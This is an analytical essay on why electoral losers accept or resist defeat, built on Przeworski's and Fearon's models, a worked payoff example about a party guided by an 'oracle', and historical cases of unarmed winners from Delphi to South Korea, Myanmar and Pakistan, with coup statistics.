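The colonels matter only after somebody has decided to attempt a coup, and most beaten politicians never do. They concede and start preparing for the next election, and the advised party would be much safer if its rivals kept doing that. Przeworski thought that workers accept capitalism while it improves their lives, and he similarly argues that losing parties accept defeat as long as they have enough to hope for from later elections.

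In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski (1999) imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The government stays on heads and leaves on tails. Nothing it does affects the toss, so it has no reason to behave well, but both sides may still obey the result. The losers might gain by rebelling today, but they do better by waiting if they have a good enough chance in later tosses. The winners might gain by refusing to toss again, but that would give the losers a reason to rebel. The arrangement has to enforce itself in this way because, as Fearon (2006) points out in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, no third party can hold a country's rulers to a promise of elections.

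Przeworski doubts that losers obey out of duty, and says he knows of no evidence that voting makes people accept the result. This is a stronger claim than his argument needs. A party leader who thinks a coup would be wrong, or who expects his own supporters to think so, has more reason not to attempt one. Legitimacy can therefore be part of a loser's calculation about whether to fight.

### A worked example

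Suppose that holding office for one term is worth 1, and that each side values the next term 0.8 as much as this one. Holding office for good is then worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. The advised party has just won, and its rivals must choose. If they accept the result, they get nothing this term and win each later election with chance q, so

value of complying = q × (0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 4q.

If they fight, they take office for good with chance p, get nothing if they fail, and pay a cost of 0.5 either way:

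value of fighting = 5p − 0.5.

With p at 0.4, fighting is worth 1.5, so the rivals comply if q, their chance of winning a future election, is at least 0.375, and fight if it is lower.

Suppose the oracle's advice lowers q to 0.1. Complying is then worth only 0.4, so the rivals fight, even though the advised party has not threatened or cheated them and has only become too good at winning.

It has two ways out if it wants to keep q at 0.1. One is to reduce the rivals' chance in a fight, for example by persuading officers that their colleagues will stay in barracks. Fighting is worth no more than complying once p falls to 0.18. The other is to give the rivals a share s of the value of office in every term they are out, including the present one. They then get s now, and in each later term they either win office or get s again:

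s + 4 × (0.1 + 0.9s) = 0.4 + 4.6s.

This reaches 1.5 when s is about 0.24. The share could consist of ministries, regional governments, money or policies the rivals care about.

The last column of the table gives the value of each outcome to the advised party, assuming that a fight would reduce its payoff by 0.5 as well.

| Situation | Rivals' chance in later elections | Rivals' chance in a fight | Complying is worth | Fighting is worth | Advised party gets |
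|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive elections | 0.375 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Party nearly always wins | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.5, after a fight |
| Party also wins over officers | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Party concedes 24% each term | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The party loses the same amount by conceding 24% as by letting its rivals win 37.5% of later elections. Either way, the rivals get the 1.5 they need to stay peaceful, out of the 5 that office is worth in total. So once the rivals' chance of winning an election falls below 37.5%, the party can't keep any further gains from better campaigning unless the rivals' chance of winning a fight also falls.

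Winning over officers seems like the better option, but it takes time, and the rivals may notice. If they know that their chance of winning a fight is 0.4 today and will be 0.18 next term, they have a strong reason to attack now. Robert Powell (2006) found that bargains tend to break down in this way when power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

The advised party could also stop providing the promised share. Przeworski uses this problem to explain why rivals hold elections instead of agreeing on a division that matches their strength. No contract can cover every situation, so whoever governs decides everything the contract leaves out. A permanent ruler could use those decisions to weaken the other side, and then ignore the contract. Taking turns in office prevents this. The party's rivals would therefore have good reason to prefer a real chance of governing to 24% of the benefits, or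 to ask for things the party can't easily take back. But control of the interior ministry or the appointment of generals would improve the rivals' chance of winning a fight, so the party would have to give them a larger share to keep them peaceful.

The party could also make defeat less frightening. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, recalls telling a reformer in Poland's Communist party that the regime would lose a competitive election. The reformer replied that the important question was what they would lose. In the example, if the losers also expect prosecutions that would lower their payoff by another 0.5, they will comply only if q is at least 0.5. An oracle that is good at finding evidence against opponents could therefore endanger its user if the user acted on everything it found.

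Przeworski, Rivero and Xi (2015) argue in *Elections as a conflict processing mechanism* that the more likely a government is to win again, the less policy can change after an election if the losers are to respect the result. A party that always wins would therefore have to avoid large policy changes.

All these calculations depend on the rivals' estimate of their own chances, which may be wrong. Politicians who have just lost by one point tend to believe they will win next time. If the oracle arranged for the advised party to win narrowly, the party's rivals might keep hoping for years, even though they had almost no chance of winning. But a run of narrow defeats would eventually look suspicious, and rivals who came to believe they had never had a chance would be back in the second row of the table.

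### Do weak losers make weak rebels?

The example treats the rivals' chance at the polls and their chance in a fight as separate numbers. Chacón, Robinson and Torvik (2011), in *When is Democracy an Equilibrium?*, argue that the two usually move together, because a party with few voters will also find few people to fight for it. If they are right, a dominant party has much less to fear from its rivals. Suppose p equals q. The rivals then comply whenever 4q is at least 5q − 0.5, which holds for any q up to 0.5. Rivals with a 10% chance at the polls would also have a 10% chance in a fight, so fighting would be worth nothing to them.

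In this model, a weak party has two reasons to prefer elections to fighting. In a campaign, it can promise voters more than the strong party does because it will probably never have to deliver, so it wins more votes than its natural support would suggest. In a fight, everyone can see who is on which side, and the winner punishes the others. People therefore avoid the side that seems likely to lose, and the weak party attracts fewer fighters than that support would suggest.

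Chacón and his co-authors begin with two countries that became independent from Britain in the late 1960s. In Mauritius, people of East Indian descent made up about 70% of the population and mostly supported the Labour Party. Its opponents had no real hope of a majority, but the country stayed democratic. In Guyana, the population was evenly divided and both sides could hope to win, but Forbes Burnham, who led one of them, turned the country into a one-party state. Two cases prove little, and Burnham ended the competition after winning rather than rebelling after a loss. Still, Mauritius counts against the view that losers accept defeat only if they have a fair chance of winning later.

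For a larger test, they turned to the Colombian conflict known as La Violencia, in which supporters of the Liberal and Conservative parties killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people from the mid-1940s to the early 1960s. From 1946 to 1950, the fighting was more intense in municipalities where the two parties had similar levels of support. This fits their model, although they say it is not a direct test. A town where nearly everyone is a Liberal also has few Conservatives to attack, so its peacefulness may tell us little about whether the losers of a national election would rebel.

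The argument also depends on why people support the winner. Labour in Mauritius won because most people belonged to the community it represented, and they would probably have stood by it in a riot. The advised party wins because it knows what to promise and when to call a vote, and someone who voted for it because of a well-timed tax cut will not necessarily risk their life to defend it.

Przeworski thinks that losers can learn from an election what would happen in a war, as long as people are about equally strong or equally armed. He thinks this no longer holds once professionals with technical equipment do the fighting. A party can then have few votes but strong support in the army. Chacón and colleagues also allow for this, with the side the army favours becoming more likely to start a fight.

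In Fearon's version of Przeworski's condition, each side's chance of winning elections has to be close enough to its chance of winning a fight. If the rivals would win a fight 40% of the time, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the value of office, both sides prefer elections as long as the rivals win between 32% and 52% of them. Below 32%, the rivals do better by fighting, and above 52%, the other side does. The 32% floor is lower than 0.375 partly because Fearon compares the options before anyone has lost.

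An oracle that advised only on campaigns would push the rivals towards the bottom of this range, because it would reduce their chance of winning elections without changing their support in the army.

### Citizens as enforcers

Fearon agrees that elections must be self-enforcing, but thinks Przeworski has not explained why anyone would hold them. If the purpose is to share power by chance, a lottery would be simpler, and the parties could set its odds to match their strength in a fight. Two parties that dislike risk would do better still with a fixed division of the benefits. Fearon doubts that people would go to the trouble of holding elections only because no contract can cover everything.

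His own explanation starts with a ruler who divides a fixed sum among the citizens each year and keeps the rest. A citizen loses something by protesting, and the ruler falls only if enough citizens protest at the same time. If each citizen knows only his own share, he can't tell whether anyone else has a grievance. When small protests also go unnoticed, the only stable outcome is that the ruler keeps everything and nobody protests.

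When election dates are fixed, everyone finds out at once if the ruler cancels a vote, and everyone knows that the others have found out too. The vote count also combines what millions of people separately know about how well the ruler has treated them. A ruler who loses and refuses to leave then faces people who know how many others want him gone. Without elections, citizens would have to judge the ruler by their own uncertain experience, and they would sometimes have to rebel to deter him from mistreating them, which harms them too.

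*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) also treats the control of rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. In its model, two groups can stop a ruler from violating their rights only if both resist. The ruler can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other so that it doesn't resist. A constitution works if each group expects the other to resist any violation, whoever the victim is. An unscrupulous party could use an oracle to find the cheapest way to keep the groups from resisting together.

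Fearon's account is more favorable to the advised party than Przeworski's because the party does not have to lose, as long as people could remove it if it governed badly. A party that governed well on good advice might win for decades, and voters would have no reason to rebel.

The same habit could protect the party from a coup. Citizens who would protest if a ruler cancelled an election may also protest if officers overturn the result of one, even if they voted for someone else. But they must believe the party would have left office if it had lost, and a party that has never lost has had no chance to prove it. An early defeat followed by a quick, orderly handover might protect the party better than another victory.

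Citizens in Fearon's account are also weaker when one side has the soldiers, and he notes that a ruling faction that controls the army may prefer to fight after losing an election. In such cases he too relies on the losers' hope of returning to office. One solution he describes is a party system that makes this possible, although voters then have less control over those who govern.

Gradual cheating is harder for citizens to resist than a cancelled election, because it gives them no single moment to act. According to Fearon, an opposition party that can detect and announce fraud helps them resist. In Gultasli's interview *Professor Przeworski*, Przeworski says that people may tolerate small transgressions but eventually resist major ones. An oracle could advise its user to cheat only in small steps, but rivals who noticed their chance of winning falling might fight before citizens acted.

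### What three thousand elections show

Przeworski collected data on about 3,000 elections worldwide between 1788 and 2008. By the end of that period, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had a peaceful handover between parties after an election. During periods when a country held elections regularly, without a coup, civil war or other major breakdown, it took nine elections on average to get the first change of government, 3.4 more to get the second and 2.3 more to get the third.

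Breakdowns also became less likely as a country went through more changes of governing party. Elections ended after three changes in Germany in 1933, five in Chile in 1973 and six in Italy in 1922. Up to 2008, when the count stops, no country with more than six changes lost its elections, unless we count France in 1940, which had nine and had just lost a war to Germany. In January 2021 a defeated American president tried and failed to stay in office in a country where the governing party had changed more than twenty times.

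This pattern could arise because losers became more willing to comply after seeing a winner leave office, or because some countries had always been better suited to elections and so collected many changes of power while the others broke down early. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right, and wealth probably accounts for part of the pattern. In the data Przeworski used in 1999, a democracy with an income below $1,000 a head had an expected life of about eight years, and none had ever fallen with an income above Argentina's in 1976, $6,055 in 1985 prices.

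People in rich countries have more to lose from a war. In the worked example, with q at 0.1 and p at 0.4, raising the cost of fighting from 0.5 to 1.6 would be enough to keep the rivals peaceful. Levine, Martinelli and Stoelinga (2021), in *Vote or Fight?*, estimate that every $100 spent on soldiers does about $2,000 of damage. They argue that income relative to the world's most productive economies matters more than absolute income, because a war does less additional harm to an economy that already works badly. The advised party would therefore be much safer in a country like Denmark than in a poor one.

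In this model, a dominant party emerges when the government would fight to keep office and the opposition would not. The opposition gives in, and any election is just for show. This dominance depends on the government's willingness to use force, so a party without soldiers could not achieve it.

Two of Przeworski's other findings are closer to the lesson of the worked example. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and they were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. Both findings fit the idea that losers need some hope of winning later to accept defeat. But a party with two-thirds of the seats can often change the constitution by itself, so some of these democracies may have fallen because the winner ended electoral competition.

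### Sweden and Japan

In Sweden and Japan, one party governed for decades and no losing party took up arms. Sweden's Social Democrats led the government from 1932 to 1976, apart from about three months in 1936, and still led it after each of the twelve parliamentary elections in between. Japan's Liberal Democrats governed from their foundation in 1955 until 1993 and stayed in office through twelve general elections. Both ruling parties left peacefully when they finally lost, and both later returned to power.

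This seems to contradict the worked example. If the opposition had had a 0.375 chance of winning each election, the chance of losing twelve in a row would have been only about 1 in 280. Its real chance of winning must have been lower, so if the example's other numbers applied, it should have fought. Something else must have kept it peaceful.

One explanation is that the elections were closer than the winners' long run of victories suggests. Sweden's Social Democrats usually won less than half the vote. After the 1973 election, the left and the centre-right had 175 seats each, and for three years the Swedish parliament settled tied votes by drawing lots. The opposition could see that it was one seat from power. The Japanese opposition had less reason for hope, although the Liberal Democrats several times fell short of a majority and had to recruit independents.

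Both parties also shared the benefits of office. The Social Democrats governed with the farmers' party in the late 1930s and again in the 1950s, and during the Second World War they brought every major opposition party except the Communists into government. In Japan, the Liberal Democrats adopted popular opposition demands on pollution and welfare in the early 1970s. Neither party held two-thirds of the lower house in these years. Changing the Japanese constitution required two-thirds of both houses, so the Socialists and their allies could block any attempt to remove its ban on war.

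Politicians inside the ruling party can be rivals too. Japan's Liberal Democrats had fifteen prime ministers in 38 years, as the party's factions competed for the job. An ambitious conservative could therefore hope to win power without leaving the party or plotting against it. Sweden had only three Social Democratic prime ministers in 44 years, so frequent turnover cannot be the whole explanation for why rivals accept defeat.

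The losers would also have had almost no chance in a fight. In 1970 the novelist Yukio Mishima took a Japanese general hostage and, from a balcony, called on the soldiers below to rise up and restore the emperor's power, but they jeered at him. American troops were stationed in Japan throughout, and until 1960 the security treaty allowed them to help put down large riots backed by a foreign power if the Japanese government asked. The Liberal Democrats therefore had American military backing as well as their own police.

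Because all these conditions were present, we can't tell which of them was necessary. The two parties show that one party can win for decades without driving its rivals to violence, but not that it can do so while winning everything or without any force behind it. They are also famous because they lasted, unlike Turkey's Democrat Party, which won three elections in a row in the 1950s before the army overthrew it in 1960.

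### When the losers have signed a deal

Losing a negotiation is similar. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two states bargaining over $100. Each could fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning and a cost of $20. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split between $31 and $69 to a war. Now suppose the whole stake is worth 1 and the advised party's rivals expect to get 0.4 from fighting, at a cost of 0.1. A deal that leaves them less than 0.3 will not hold, however skilfully the party negotiated it, because they would do better by fighting. If a fight would also cost the party 0.1, it should be willing to leave them as much as 0.5. The oracle's skill can decide where the deal falls in this range, so the party could get 0.7 instead of 0.5. That skill could also prevent some wars. Fearon argues that rational states can miss a deal they would both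 prefer because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it, and a good forecaster would be harder to bluff. Some deals also change what the rivals could get next time, as in Powell's example of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938, when the territory at stake would affect each side's strength in later disputes. If the advised party asks a neighbour for a strip of land with a fortress on it, the neighbour has to consider every demand the party could make once it holds the fortress.

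## What happened to winners who did not command armed force?

A bargaining model can show when rivals would gain by fighting, but we need history to learn what happens to the winner when they fight. Each winner in the table gained a position through answers, preaching or votes, and none had an army that would reliably defend that position. For each, we can ask how they won, who commanded force, who changed sides, and whether anyone recovered the position.

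| Winner | How they won | Who commanded force | Who changed sides | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, 356–346 BC | Answers to questions | Neighbouring states, then the Phocian occupiers | The last Phocian commander, who made terms with Philip | Yes, by Philip II of Macedon |
| Gregory VII, 1076–85 | Religious authority | German princes, Henry IV, the pope's Italian allies | Cardinals and citizens of Rome, against him | No, though Norman troops freed him |
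| Savonarola, 1494–98 | Preaching | The city government | The crowd and the government, against him | No |
| Algeria, 1991–92 | Votes | The army | Few | No |
| Myanmar, 2020–26 | Votes | The army | Some soldiers and police, towards the winners | Not by November 2026 |
| Pakistan, 2024–26 | Votes | The army | Many of the party's own politicians, against it | Not by November 2026 |
| Venezuela, 2024–26 | Votes | The losing president | Few | No, though American troops seized the loser |
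| South Korea, 2024 | Votes | The president | Commanders and some of the president's party | Never lost |
| Costa Rica, 1948 and 1955 | Votes | The losing side in 1948, foreign-backed invaders in 1955 | Few | Yes, by a rebel army in 1948 and with allied help in 1955 |

### Delphi

Delphi is the closest historical match to an oracle in the modern sense. At Apollo's sanctuary, a priestess called the Pythia answered questions from Greek cities and foreign kings about where to found colonies, whether to fight and which laws to adopt. Her clients thanked the god with gold and silver. They often asked about plans they had already made, so Delphi probably had less influence on events than its fame suggests. It was also a small town that relied for protection on the Amphictyonic League, a group of neighbouring peoples who had sworn to defend the sanctuary.

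The League had fined the Phocians, who lived around Delphi, for farming sacred land. In 356 BC their general Philomelus responded by seizing the sanctuary. The historian Diodorus, writing three centuries later, reported that the Pythia at first refused to prophesy in the way Philomelus demanded. When he threatened her, she told him he could do as he pleased, and he announced that this was the answer he had wanted.

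Thebes, Thessaly and other members of the League went to war with the Phocians, who were occupying Delphi. Athens and Sparta, both hostile to Thebes, took the Phocian side, so respect for the oracle did little to decide which side a city joined. The Phocians melted down the offerings that the oracle's answers had attracted and used them to pay mercenaries, which kept them fighting for ten years. Diodorus put the value of the offerings at more than 10,000 talents, equivalent to about 260 tonnes of silver.

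The Thebans could not finish the war and asked Philip II of Macedon for help. In 346 BC the Phocian commander Phalaecus made terms with Philip and marched away with his 8,000 mercenaries, and the Phocians surrendered. Delphi regained its sanctuary, but its new protector, Philip, was stronger than all the old ones together. He took the Phocians' two votes on the League's council and presided over the games at Delphi. Seven years later the League invited him back to lead another sacred war. This brought his army into central Greece, where he defeated Athens and Thebes in 338. The Athenian orator Demosthenes complained that the Pythia was by then speaking for Philip.

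### Gregory VII

In January 1076 the German king Henry IV was quarrelling with Pope Gregory VII over the right to appoint bishops, and had his bishops declare the pope deposed. Gregory excommunicated Henry and released his subjects from their oaths. By October the German princes had told Henry they would stop recognising him as king unless he obtained absolution within a year of his excommunication. In January 1077 he crossed the Alps and, by Gregory's account, stood barefoot for three days outside the castle of Canossa before the pope absolved him.

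Pope Gregory VII humbled King Henry IV by excommunicating him, but he relied on people who had armed force. Many of the princes had already fought against Henry in Saxony and wanted to be rid of him, and the excommunication gave them a reason that others would accept. The castle at Canossa, where Henry sought absolution, belonged to Matilda of Tuscany, a countess with her own troops.

In 1080 Gregory excommunicated Henry again and predicted that he would soon be dead or deposed. This time most German bishops stayed with Henry, and Rudolf, the rival king whom Gregory supported, died that autumn. Gregory had the same authority and used the same words as in 1076, but fewer armed people were ready to act on them.

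Henry appointed a rival pope and marched on Rome. In 1084, after three years of intermittent siege, thirteen cardinals deserted Gregory and the Romans opened their gates. Gregory held out in a fortress until Robert Guiscard, the Norman ruler of southern Italy, arrived with an army. The Normans freed him but sacked the city, and the Romans were so angry that he had to leave with his rescuers. He died in Salerno in May 1085.

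Gregory's ideas fared better than he did. Later popes carried on the dispute, and in 1122 Henry's son gave up the right to invest bishops with the ring and staff, the symbols of their spiritual office. Gregory had persuaded enough of the clergy for the argument to continue without him, but the concession took almost four decades and did nothing for his own position.

### Savonarola

Girolamo Savonarola, the friar Machiavelli used as his example of an unarmed prophet, had predicted that a foreign king would come to punish Italy. The prediction made him famous when Charles VIII of France invaded in 1494 and the Medici family fled Florence. He helped to negotiate with the French and then preached in favour of a Great Council open to about 3,000 citizens, which the city set up. He held no public office, and the city's armed men answered to the Signoria, a government whose members served two-month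 terms.

Savonarola had to keep both the crowd and each new Signoria on his side. In 1497 Pope Alexander VI excommunicated him, and in early 1498 the pope threatened to punish the whole city, which would have exposed Florentine merchants' goods abroad to seizure. In April 1498 a rival friar challenged Savonarola's followers to prove his claims by walking through fire. Thousands came to watch, but the two sides argued for hours until rain ended the event. The next day a mob attacked his convent, and the Signoria, which by then had a majority hostile to him, arrested him. Its officials tortured him and executed him in May.

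Savonarola lost his position within about a day of one public disappointment, which makes him a good example of the weakness Weber described in charismatic authority. Soldiers might have saved him, but so might a better-timed refusal of the challenge, which good advice could have brought about. His followers returned to power in 1527, when Florence expelled the Medici again. Three years later an army of the emperor and the pope restored the family.

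### Algeria and Myanmar

Algeria held the first round of its first free parliamentary election on 26 December 1991. The Islamic Salvation Front, an Islamist party that had built support through mosques and charity, won 188 of the 430 seats outright and needed only 28 more for a majority. But only roughly a quarter of registered voters had backed it, and its total of about 3.3 million votes was about a million lower than in the 1990 local elections.

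In January 1992, Algeria's generals made the president resign and cancelled the election before its second round. The authorities banned the Front in March and sent thousands of its members to camps in the Sahara. Przeworski includes the generals among the rulers who had good reason to worry about what the winners would do to them. The main trade union federation and some secular parties shared their fear and had called for the vote to be stopped. Algerians were therefore divided in much the way that, in Weingast's model, lets a ruler get away with violating one group's rights.

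Some soldiers deserted, but the army held together. Many of the Front's supporters took up arms, and the civil war that followed killed perhaps 150,000 people. The Front's armed wing declared a ceasefire in 1997 without regaining anything the Front had lost, and the state never lifted its ban on the Front.

The winners in Myanmar had much broader support. Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy won 396 of the 476 seats up for election in November 2020, against 33 for the party the army supported. But the army had written the constitution, which gave it a quarter of the seats in parliament and control of the defence, home affairs and border ministries. On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi, President Win Myint and other leaders.

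Millions of people in Myanmar protested or went on strike, and several thousand soldiers and police officers deserted, but no large unit changed sides. Soldiers there often live on bases with their families and depend on army businesses for part of their welfare, so they are slow to learn what other citizens think, and a deserter puts his whole household at risk. After troops shot protesters, opponents of the army formed militias and allied with ethnic armed groups that had fought the state for decades. These forces have captured large areas but have not freed the people who won the election.

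The army has since held its own election. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar’s parliament elects ruling general as president, keeping the army in charge* (2026), the authorities blocked major opposition parties from running, or the parties refused to compete on unfair terms. In April 2026 the resulting parliament chose General Min Aung Hlaing, who had led the coup, as president, with 429 of 584 votes. The constitution does not let a president command the army, so he handed command to a close aide. Suu Kyi, then 80, was serving a 27-year sentence. In November the Burmese broadcaster DVB's *German envoy marks ousted President Win Myint’s 75th birthday* (2026) reported a call for Win Myint's release, nearly six years after his arrest.

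Foreign governments still disapprove of the general's government, but they increasingly deal with it anyway. *Myanmar's army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN ties* (2026) reports that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations met in November without Myanmar and made its full return conditional on progress towards peace. Yet nearly half of the bloc's eleven members had stepped up their own dealings with the general's government since the election. He has proposed a peace conference, which a state newspaper says will take place in February 2028. By then the war, which has already killed more than 100,000 people, will have lasted seven years.

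### Pakistan and Venezuela

Pakistan's army prevailed over Imran Khan without seizing any ministries. Khan, a former cricketer who became prime minister in 2018, fell out with the generals and lost office in a parliamentary no-confidence vote in April 2022. In May 2023 his arrest set off riots in which crowds attacked military buildings, and hundreds of his supporters went to prison. His party denies involvement in the attacks. Dozens of its politicians left within weeks of the riots, many of them soon after their release from custody. Khan has been in jail since August 2023.

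Khan still campaigned in the February 2024 election. In December his party held an online rally and played a speech of about four minutes in an artificial copy of his voice, based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. After the vote, the party used the same voice to claim victory. The Supreme Court had taken away the party's ballot symbol, a cricket bat, in a country where many voters cannot read and rely on symbols. Even so, candidates backed by the party won 93 of the 264 seats declared, more than any party. Its rivals formed a coalition without it. No party won a majority in the official count, but Khan's supporters say officials falsified the results to deny them one.

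The software let Khan reach voters from prison, but it did not affect his imprisonment. In December 2025 a judge sitting inside the jail sentenced Khan and his wife to 17 years each over gifts from the Saudi government, according to India Today NE's *Imran Khan, wife Bushra Bibi sentenced to 17 years*. Khan responded through his lawyer by telling the chief minister of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province his party governs, to prepare a street movement, as Dawn's *Imran calls for protest after yet another verdict* reports. In June 2026 a court in Lahore sentenced several of the party's former lawmakers to ten years each, according to Latif's *Pakistani court convicts opposition leaders in case related to 2023 attacks* (2026).

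Imran Khan has won many of his legal arguments. *Former Pakistan PM Imran Khan back in jail after medical treatment* (2026) reports that by November 2026 courts had suspended or overturned all but one of his convictions, but he was still in his cell. In August the Supreme Court had ordered his transfer to a particular hospital. Hindustan Times' *‘I may not return alive’* describes an open letter in which Khan complained that the authorities had not carried out the order, and that constitutional amendments had "closed off" the relief courts had granted him. This is his account, and the government denies that his prosecution is political. But it fits what we would expect when judges can rule but the jailers answer to someone else.

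Pakistan is the closest parallel to the advised party's friendly prosecutor. But more than three years of appeals to judges have not freed Imran Khan, and each new case has given the authorities another reason to hold him.

Venezuela's opposition had stronger proof that it had won. The authorities barred its most popular politician, María Corina Machado, so a retired diplomat, Edmundo González, ran against President Nicolás Maduro on 28 July 2024. The electoral council declared that Maduro had won by about 52% to 43% but never published the detailed results. The opposition had expected this, and its volunteers collected the printed tallies from more than 80% of the voting machines and put them online. Those tallies showed González ahead by about 67% to 30%.

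Venezuelans now had the shared knowledge of the result that Fearon thought would help citizens to resist. It made protest easier, and they protested in large numbers, but it did not make soldiers any less willing to suppress the protests. The defence minister declared the army loyal to Maduro, the security forces arrested about 2,000 people, and some two dozen died. González fled to Spain in September.

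In January 2026 American forces attacked targets in Venezuela, seized Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president with the army's recognition. President Trump said Machado lacked the support and respect in the country to lead it. The United States had removed Maduro, who lost the election to González, but it had other priorities and did not put González in office.

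### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's opposition parties won a large majority in the National Assembly in April 2024. The president, Yoon Suk Yeol, commanded the army. Late on 3 December he declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the Assembly. Under the constitution, a president must end martial law if a majority of all 300 members demands it. Lawmakers rushed to the building, some climbing the fence. Citizens crowded around the soldiers, and staff blocked the corridors with furniture. At about one in the morning, the 190 members who had got in voted unanimously to end martial law. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's own party, whose leader had opposed the declaration from the start. The troops began to withdraw, and Yoon agreed to end martial law before dawn.

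The Assembly had no soldiers to enforce its vote. The vote worked because every commander learned at the same moment that his orders were now illegal and that the other commanders knew this too. Many had already been reluctant. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber but that he had not done so. The Assembly impeached Yoon eleven days later, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and the opposition leader won the election that June.

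The defeat of Yoon's martial law in South Korea is the most encouraging case for a party that relies on persuasion, but the lawmakers only narrowly succeeded. They needed 151 members in the chamber to vote it down before the troops cleared the room. Yoon had told few people about his plan, so the units arrived late and with unclear orders. A better organised president might have blocked the doors first. The soldiers had also grown up in a democracy where two former presidents, both generals, had gone to prison in the 1990s for an earlier coup, so they could guess that they would be punished if this one failed.

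### Costa Rica

Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, but the winner of that year's presidential election took office only because someone else had won a war. Otilio Ulate, the opposition candidate, won the vote in February, but a congress controlled by his opponents annulled it. José Figueres, a landowner, then led an uprising with weapons from Guatemala. The fighting lasted about six weeks and killed around 2,000 people. Figueres governed for eighteen months, dissolved the army he had beaten, and handed the presidency to Ulate in November 1949.

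Without an army, Costa Rica had no officers who could stage a coup, but it could still be invaded. In January 1955 exiles crossed the border from Nicaragua, with the support of its ruler, Anastasio Somoza, to overthrow Figueres, who had by then won an election himself. Costa Rica had police and volunteers to defend it. The Organization of American States, a regional body, sent investigators and asked members to help, and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter aircraft for a dollar each. The invasion collapsed within weeks.

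In Przeworski's election data, Costa Rica's run of regular elections ended in 1948 after three changes of governing party. A new run began soon afterwards and has continued since. It is hard to say how much of this is due to Costa Rica having no army, because the country also had the backing of the United States, which had its own reasons to keep Central America quiet. Haiti disbanded its army in 1995 with much less success. In 2004 a rebellion whose leaders included former soldiers helped drive out its elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide.

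Once in office, the advised party could in principle follow Costa Rica's example and abolish the army. That would get rid of the colonels but make the naval blockade easier, and the party would have to survive the months when the officers knew they were about to lose their jobs.

### How often soldiers attack elected governments

We cannot tell from the nine cases how common such attacks are. The standard source is the dataset that the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell still updates the dataset. On 29 August 2026 he provisionally added an attempt in Niger, and he has announced substantial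 revisions, so the totals will change.

*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu 2024) counts 491 coup attempts in this dataset between 1950 and 2023, of which 245 succeeded. Over more than 12,000 country-years, that is about four attempts for every hundred years that a country exists. *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (Council on Foreign Relations 2026) also counts more than 490. These figures cover all kinds of government, and the risk differs greatly from one kind to another. The last column below applies Zhu's shares to the overall rate.

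| Type of government | Share of country-years | Share of coup attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 5.6% | 22% | about 16 |
| Personal rule by one leader | 13% | 23% | about 7 |
| Dominant party | 22.6% | 16.7% | about 3 |
| All others, including democracies | about 59% | about 38% | about 3 |

The last row mixes democracies with monarchies and governments that fit no category, so it is only a rough guide. Curtis Bell's *Coup d'État and Democracy* compares democracies directly with civilian governments that are not democracies. Both face coup attempts about equally often, but attempts against democracies are nearly twice as likely to succeed. Bell argues that legal limits on what elected leaders can do to suspected rivals give those rivals less reason to plot, since they have less to fear, but also leave the leaders more exposed if they do. Democracies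 are about half as likely to repress suspected plotters.

The advised party would face the same choice. An oracle might identify the officers who were plotting, but a lawful government cannot jail them on a prediction. If the party broke the law to jail them, it would give other officers a reason to fear it.

The supplement to *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) is a more useful source on successful attacks on democracies. It lists thirteen coups from 1990 to 2014, or about one every two years. If the world had roughly a hundred democracies in a typical year of that period, the yearly risk for each was about 0.5%. At that rate, a democracy has a 78% chance of going fifty years without a coup. But the risk varies by country. Thailand and Fiji each appear on the list twice, and no country in western Europe appears.

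Thailand is especially relevant because the same political movement kept winning elections. Parties loyal to Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications billionaire, won in 2001 and 2005, and the army overthrew him in 2006. His allies won again in 2007, and a court dissolved their party the following year. His sister Yingluck won in 2011. In 2014 a court removed her, and the army seized power two weeks later. Voters continued to support the movement and twice returned it to government, but it stayed in office only as long as the judges and generals allowed it to.

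Some other leaders on Bermeo's list regained power. About 20,000 American troops returned Aristide to Haiti in 1994, three years after a coup. Pakistan's army overthrew Nawaz Sharif in 1999. He won an election in 2013, after the generals had allowed competitive elections again, and a court ruling removed him from office four years later. So a leader can regain power by persuasion, but it can take more than a decade and depends on those who command armed force allowing another election.

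Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful coups in Africa between August 2020 and November 2025. At least six removed an elected president, though opponents disputed several of those elections. None of the six had returned to office by the end of 2025. In Niger, the head of the presidential guard overthrew Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. West African governments threatened to restore him by force but did not. When soldiers in Benin announced in December 2025 that they had removed President Patrice Talon, Nigeria sent fighter jets and troops at his government's request, and he stayed in office. Both presidents had the support of the same regional alliance, but Talon's guards had kept him free and most of his army was still fighting for him, which made it much easier for others to help.

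### Winners missing from the lists

These cases make the advised party's chances look worse than they are, because histories tend to record the winners who were attacked and leave out those who were not. Suppose a thousand parties win elections without reliable control of the army, and their rivals attack twenty of them and remove fifteen. A reader who hears only about the attacks will conclude that three in four such winners fall, although the true share is 1.5%. Most of the winners in Przeworski's 3,000 elections took office without trouble.

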